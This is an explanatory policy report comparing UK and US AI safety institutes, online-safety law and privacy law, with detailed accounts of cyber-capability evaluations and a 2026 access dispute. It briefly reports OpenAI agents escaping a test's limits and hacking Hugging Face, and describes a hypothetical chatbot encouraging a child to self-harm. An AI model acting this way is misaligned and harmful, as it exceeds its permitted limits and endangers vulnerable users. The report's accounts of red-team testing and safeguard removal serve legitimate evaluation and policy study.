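# AI safety institutes, online-harms rules and privacy reform: how countries' early approaches compare

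## Three government responses: testing institutes, online-safety law and privacy law

Since 2023, governments have responded to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in three ways. They have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. They have begun to extend online-safety laws written with social media in mind to cover chatbots and synthetic images. They have also applied privacy law to the companies that build and run AI systems, and several countries are rewriting their privacy laws.

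An AI safety institute examines models, the trained software that turns prompts into text or images. An online-harms regime governs services, such as websites and apps, and what users encounter on them. Privacy law governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A chatbot involves all three because it puts a model inside a service that collects data about its users. Much of the recent lawmaking concerns children, who have taken up chatbots faster than adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that about two thirds of adults use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

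Data-protection law is the oldest of the three. The German state of Hesse passed the first one in 1970, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The main online-safety laws are Australia's from 2021, the EU's Digital Services Act from 2022 and the UK's Online Safety Act from October 2023. The first AI safety institutes followed a week after the UK act.

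### Institutes and voluntary access

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on managing AI risks together (Hughes 2023, *UK AI Safety Summit*). On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China took up testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

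The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that participants acknowledged new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Governments said they "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in the capacity to do this. The wording is noncommittal throughout, and no company took on an obligation to hand over a model.

Britain launched its institute that day, and the United States announced one during the summit, according to the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the British institute's first task was to set up systems to test powerful new models "before they launch". In this pre-release evaluation, an outside body tests a model before the developer offers it to the public. Evaluators typically give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it can do something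 dangerous, and try to get past its safeguards. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Such testing usually relies on voluntary access, which a developer can withdraw. The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute, has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. But in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

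A regulator with statutory powers does not rely on companies' goodwill, because a company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law. Ofcom, for example, can demand information from the services it regulates, and senior managers who fail to ensure that their company complies can face criminal action.

### Online-safety law and the duty of care

An online-harms regime requires services to manage the risk of illegal or harmful content and appoints a regulator to enforce this. Many such regimes now rest on a duty of care, a legal duty to assess foreseeable harm to users and take reasonable steps against it, rather than on a list of prohibitions. Jeremy Wright was the minister in charge when the British government drew up its plans in 2018 and 2019. He explained the choice to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026, saying that a list of dos and don'ts goes out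 of date almost as soon as somebody finishes writing it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Neither members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct the transcript.

Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to devise the British model, gave the committee a second reason: companies control the design of their services, so it is fair to hold them responsible for its effects. She also described a weakness in the model, which is that Ofcom's codes have concentrated on measures the Act explicitly mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. A broad duty may be quite narrow in practice if the regulator wants a clear instruction before it acts.

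The British duties are strictest for children. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer (2025) lists content that encourages self-harm among the material that services must prevent children from seeing, even when it is legal. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases, it can require payment firms and internet providers to cut off a site, if a court agrees.

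To treat children differently, a service has to know which users are children. Age assurance covers any method of checking or estimating a user's age, from identity documents to software that estimates age from a face. It means collecting more personal data, so privacy law applies.

### Privacy law and the companion chatbot

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. It must explain that use clearly, collect no more than it needs and build protection into its product's design. A data protection authority, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces these duties. The ICO also has a Children's Code of 15 standards for online services. Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a company to assess the risks of high-risk processing before it starts, and one of the infringements in the ICO's *MediaLab penalty notice* (2026) was under that article.

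Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, has applied these rules to Replika, an app from the US company Luka in which users create a "virtual companion" as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante ordered a block on the app in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarised the findings in *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. Until the block, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did not check users' ages, although it said minors could not use the service. The Garante also found the later age checks deficient and ordered Luka to comply with the rules. None of the infringements concerned what Replika told its users.

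A companion chatbot is one that people design or use for continuing personal or emotional conversation. Replika is a clear case, but the definition also includes products designed for other purposes that people use this way. McStay (2026), in *Intimate functionality*, argues that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and treat it more as a confidant than as a romantic partner. A rule that covers only apps sold as companions, or only romantic ones, would miss most of that use.

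### One conversation, followed through three authorities

Suppose a 14-year-old in Britain opens a chatbot app, enters a false year of birth and spends several weeks telling the chatbot how worthless she feels. The chatbot agrees with her and eventually encourages her to hurt herself. Users of the app can talk only to the chatbot, which cannot search the web or produce pornography.

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot. He was 14, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Generative AI and chatbots*. A speaker in the House of Lords described a test in which campaigners posed as a 13-year-old and ChatGPT gave dangerous advice within minutes (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

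The AI Security Institute might have examined the model behind the app before its release if the developer had agreed. Its staff could have simulated a distressed child and told the developer what happened. They probably would not have done so, because the institute describes its evaluations on its website as being about national security and public safety. A test of the model might have missed the problem anyway, because one model can behave differently in two apps. The company that runs a chatbot also shapes its behaviour through standing instructions to the model, hidden settings and automatic moderation. The institute has no access to the girl's conversation and no power to demand it or impose a penalty.

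Ofcom can do nothing about this app, although it looks like the obvious authority. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. If the girl had read the same words in another user's post on a social network, the network would have had a duty to protect her from them.

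Small design changes would alter the answer. If the app had live web search, it would become a "search service". If users could build their own characters and publish them for others to talk to, it would become a "user-to-user service", the Act's term for social media and similar platforms. Ofcom could then require a risk assessment, demand records and impose a fine. If the app could produce pornography, the only added duty would be to keep children away from that material with "highly effective" age assurance, which would not address self-harm.

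The ICO has jurisdiction however the app is designed, because the app processes the girl's messages and her supposed age. It could demand the company's risk assessment, ask for its legal basis for using a child's confidences, examine the age check, order changes and impose a fine. In February 2026 it fined the social media platform Reddit £14.47 million for unlawful use of children's data, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, though Reddit reportedly plans to appeal. Courts can overturn such fines. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*. If the Replika decision is a guide, an ICO case would focus on how the company handled the girl's data and treat the encouragement to self-harm only as background.

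### Why rules for social media fit chatbots badly

Ofcom's difficulty comes from section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which sets two conditions for "user-generated content". A user of the service must have generated, uploaded or shared the content, and another user must be able to encounter it there. A reply from a company's own chatbot fails the first condition because a bot counts as a user only if the provider does not control it. If the reply is private, it also fails the second, because only the person typing will read it.

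This made sense for social media, where a company hosts what strangers write and the harm grows as a post spreads. The usual remedies suit that pattern, since users can report a post, moderators can remove it, and engineers can change the ranking system that pushed it to children. In a child's private chat with a chatbot, only the child can report a message, and only after reading it. There is also no outside author to pursue, because the company's own model generated the message. If anything, that strengthens the case for holding the company responsible.

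Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services may achieve little. The Act requires services to assess how "easily, quickly and widely" content may spread, which does not address harm within one conversation. A chatbot can also do harm over many messages, none of them illegal or harmful on its own. Rei-Anderson also doubts that the Act covers what the model writes, even on services already in scope. Ofcom's 2024 letter treats anything from a user-made chatbot as user-generated content, but Rei-Anderson replies that no other user encounters a private exchange.

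Section 55 gives Ofcom a possible answer. If a user-made bot counts as a user, the child talking to it is the "other user" that the definition requires. The dispute would then be about whether the provider controls a character that a customer designed but that runs on the provider's model, and the section does not settle that.

Extending the rules also has drawbacks. Rei-Anderson warns that a duty to find illegal output could push companies into monitoring private conversations, and that a site that hosts models for download could hardly assess each one. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects that many bills copy age verification, content restrictions and bans that were already ineffective on social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. The objection to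 copying is sound, but parental controls would not help the girl in the example if her parents did not know she had an account.

### Acts, bills, codes and guidance

How far each of these rules binds a company depends on the rule's legal form. A bill is a proposal before a legislature and binds nobody. An Act is law, though its duties may start much later. Britain's Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, but Ofcom could not enforce its duties on illegal content until March 2025. Acts often leave the detail to regulations, which ministers make later using powers the Act gives them.

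The regulator issues codes and guidance. Under the British Act, a code of practice recommends steps, and a company must either follow them or show that its own approach is equally effective, as Lewis Silkin's *The Online Safety Bill*, another law firm's note, explains. Codes in other countries can have a different status. Guidance explains how the regulator understands the law. Regulators also publish papers with no legal force, such as Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper on AI search which states that it is not formal guidance and requires no action from providers.

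In 2026, Australia's lower house added protection for children to the Digital Duty of Care Bill, covering chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, according to *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026), an article on the online-safety education site Children of the Digital Age.

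Britain has the power to apply its online-safety law to more AI chatbots but has not yet used it. In March 2026 two ministers conceded that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application" to generative AI and proposed a power to add the services it missed by regulation (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). That power is now in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. On 8 December, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) opened a consultation on how to use it, with regulations to follow in 2027. Until then, Ofcom cannot regulate the app in the example. The proposals also cover only illegal content. Intentionally encouraging serious self-harm is a crime in Britain, so the regulations could cover the worst of what the chatbot wrote, but they would leave out lawful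 material about self-harm that a social network must already keep from a 14-year-old.

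## The UK AI Security Institute: testing that depends on companies' agreement

Britain has a regulator for online services but none for AI models. The closest equivalent is the AI Security Institute, which can publish its findings and warn ministers but cannot make a company fix a fault or delay a launch. The leading developers have mostly let it test their models anyway, apart from an interruption in September 2026.

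### From taskforce to institute

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute began with a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. That year the government also set up a taskforce with an initial £100 million, which Sunak turned into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

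In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name did not change the institute's legal position, and its work changed less than it might appear. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluations since November 2023, before the renaming, in areas critical to national security and public safety.

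The institute's current place in government is less clear. Its website still puts it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office also announced in September 2026 that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would become its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). This suggests that the centre of government is directing the institute more closely, whichever department formally hosts its staff.

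The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". It has also put more than £15 million into grants for outside research. The latest Budget added £500 million to cover frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it is unclear how much of that will go to the institute.

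### How an evaluation works

Testers need the developer's agreement to evaluate an unreleased model, and it matters which version the developer supplies. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of what gets through, so a tester who has only the public version may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a Chinese model and compared it with US models whose safeguards they had disabled, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST. Outsiders can rarely get a closed model in that state without the developer's help.

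Some of the institute's cyber tests are narrow tasks that test a single skill, often through a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The full set has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with no security training might manage the easiest, while the hardest require ten or more years of experience. Other tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers on which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

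A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators connect it to a computer. In the institute's original tests on one range, software passed the model's commands to machines running Kali Linux, an operating system that includes many hacking tools, and returned the results for the model to use in its next command (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). This loop continues until the model finishes or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Evaluators repeat each test several times because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

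The institute also wrote Inspect, software for running evaluations, and released it as open source in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver determines how the model attempts them, for instance by answering directly or by using tools in a loop like the one above. The scorer marks the result by matching it against the answer, running a check or having another model grade it. Inspect can confine a model's commands to an isolated environment, and it keeps a log of each run that evaluators can read to see why an attempt failed.

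Because these parts are separate, a researcher can run the same test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name. That makes results easier to compare and lets other institutes and companies repeat one another's work. Evaluators may still keep the tasks private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers.

The institute shares its test results with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards, and with officials in Britain and allied governments. It also publishes some results, but not always quickly. During 2025 it measured the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but it published nothing on how far they trailed the leading models until the summer of 2026.

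### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives results for both kinds of test. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was allowed five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

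The harder test was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. It has about 20 computers on four connected sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and extract sensitive data from a protected database. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

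Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often. A result of three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

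Scores on this kind of test also depend partly on the token budget the tester sets. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. A determined attacker might use a larger budget than the tester did.

In other respects the range was easier than a real target. Nobody was defending the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the database. The evaluators had also told the model to attack and given it a way into the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result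 is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones.

Two ministers quickly cited the institute's tests of Mythos in an open letter urging businesses to strengthen their basic security, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. The institute has an effect mainly in this way, because it can influence companies and officials only by telling them something they did not know.

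### Tests that models outgrow

The institute responded to the Mythos result by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The range follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend and has no deliberately planted entry point.

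OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The headline figure of five hours comes from a single run, which cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

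The results partly address the main objection to the April evaluation, because the models found routes that nobody had put there for them. However, the results still come from a simulation, and the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that a member of the public would meet. The range took five months to build but was out of date the first time anyone used it, because two models passed the test every time. The test therefore cannot show which of the two is better, except by speed and cost, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

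Both models were from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, the public has no independent comparison between companies on the institute's hardest test.

### How far open-weight models trail

A developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures don't work on an open model once people have downloaded its weights, and they can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The institute has therefore tried to measure how soon open models gain the abilities of the best closed ones. It does not need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights are public.

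The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in tests of models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 of the narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February. The upper figure comes from a range called The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute considers the second comparison weaker because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

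The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides a rough check on the estimate. The table compares Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones with the earlier results.

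| Model | Announced or released | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models tested by July 2026 | Various | Closed | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

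Kimi K3 roughly matched the average of a closed model five months older, which fits the institute's range, but it was more than 11 steps behind the best closed models of the time. Because closed models improved so much in the spring, the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match those gains. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

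If the estimate holds, defenders such as hospitals and councils have about half a year to prepare between the first closed model with a new hacking ability and an open one that anybody can run without safeguards.

### The access dispute of September 2026

By 9 September 2026 the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it in the House of Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The reason was not public at that point.

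Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

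Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. It is less clear whether OpenAI held anything back, because the company declined to comment.

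On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute models before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. OpenAI supplied a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the institute tested it from the 10th to the 13th.

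The two newspaper reports were published 17 days apart, but the institute went without Anthropic's model for longer, because the company had already withheld it by 9 September. The exact length of time the institute went without the model is not public.

The White House's request was enough to interrupt the institute's work, without an order or a change in the law. The work turned out to need the American government's consent as well as the companies'. Britain regained its access through diplomacy, but it has no legal means of preventing another interruption.

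### "Guardrails for growth"

Members of Parliament were already uneasy about voluntary arrangements. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

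That committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own inquiry report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report calls the institute's work invaluable but argues that it is unsafe for that work to depend on companies' goodwill. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

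The committee identified ten gaps in British law and policy. Five limit what the government can find out:

- There is no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
- They need not report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Three more gaps concern control over the companies. The committee found insufficient controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models. The last two gaps are the lack of any definition of acceptable harm and risk, and inadequate ways to hold a company liable and obtain redress.

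The committee made recommendations on all ten, including statutory access. Access would achieve little by itself. Britain has no agreed threshold for judging a model too dangerous to release, and no power to stop a launch. Even if the institute had concluded in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was too dangerous, Britain could not have stopped its release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during the company's own testing, so an examination shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

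To fill the gaps, the committee suggested combining targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. The statutory duty resembles the duty of care in online-safety law, but it would apply to companies that build models as well as those that run services.

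### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for the present system is that companies based outside Britain have given a British body early versions of their most valuable products with the safeguards switched off. Companies might share less under a legal power if they responded by providing only the minimum the law required and sending their lawyers to the meetings. Engineers may also tell an institute less about problems they only partly understand if it can impose penalties. These fears are reasonable but hard to test, because Britain has never tried the alternative.

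A more concrete difficulty is that, as the committee acknowledges, most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make access a condition of offering a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its British launch. A statutory power would also have been of limited use in September, because it would have given Anthropic a legal reason to refuse an informal request from the White House, but not an order. Such an order is a realistic possibility, since Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

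A legal right of access would therefore protect the institute better against a reluctant company than against a determined American government. It still seems worth having, because companies have cooperated while it suited them, and it may suit them less as their models become more valuable and the findings more alarming. A minister or regulator, rather than the institute, could hold the power and call on the institute's scientists, who would remain researchers.

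Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety. After the September dispute, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but no British authority can enforce this.

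The measures Narayan announced on 12 October, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), mostly concern resilience. The government will extend pilots that used frontier AI to help find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre will work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than existing emergency plans allow for. Ministers also promised to support techniques for verifying companies' claims about how they developed and tested a system.

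The nearest thing to legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Ministers are considering whether to use the bill and the wider rules around it to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. They are also considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. This could partly close the gap in incident reporting that the committee identified, but it would not give the institute a right to test models.

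### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave a broader warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that produced "Guardrails for growth", published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

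The directors told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were unsure how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

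The published cyber tests support part of this judgement about where development is heading, because they show models' abilities rising faster than the institute expected. They cannot establish that the judgement is correct. If the directors are right, testing models shortly before release will also miss more of the danger, because the most important systems may be the ones companies use internally to build the next generation.

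Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a commitment to developing AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne asked whether developers would accept this, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles had come partly from conversations with the companies, some of which were worried about the lack of guardrails.

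The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but they are free to decline.

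## The US testing centre and its move towards the White House

The US testing centre dates from the same 2023 summit as the British institute but has remained much smaller. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has had three names in three years. During 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing reports on individual models and came partly under the direction of the White House.

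### One centre, three names

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, the institute started with $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. More than 280 organisations had joined its research consortium by December 2024.

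In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Like the British institute, it could not require the companies to act on its findings.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in Counsel Stack's online edition of the US Code. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". By March 2026 its priorities had moved a long way from those of 2023, and only one, supporting secure deployment, came close to the original purpose. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed the other four: spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and protecting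 American AI from adversaries.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, after the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's preferred term for AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but in official American documents it now covers AI in general.

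NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present tasks. The centre is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks adversaries' models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the same small staff examines American companies' products and argues abroad for lighter rules on them.

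### What the centre published before the halt

NIST's list of individual model evaluations for 2026 includes DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, GLM-5.2 in the summer and Kimi K3, which the centre tested jointly with the British institute. All three are open-weight Chinese models, so the centre did not need their developers' cooperation to test them.

The July test of Kimi K3 was among the last before the halt. Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, compared with up to seven in ten for the best American models with their safeguards disabled.

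Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference is probably not luck. If two models were equally good, a gap as wide as one success against seven would occur only about one time in 50. But choosing the best of several American models for the comparison makes the gap look somewhat wider than it would between two models picked in advance. The result gave officials a measure of how far a Chinese competitor trailed, and it gave the public a figure for what American models could do with their safeguards off.

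ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, says that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

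NIST still issues the centre's guidance, including a paper on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, so the article's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. A draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI with a task, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. This guidance helps others run tests, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

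The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order that now shapes American pre-release testing on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns cybersecurity. It told the Treasury, for instance, to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Its third section gave officials 60 days to design a testing scheme, which works as follows:

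1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides this using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
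3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count only the time before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft, from May, gave the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

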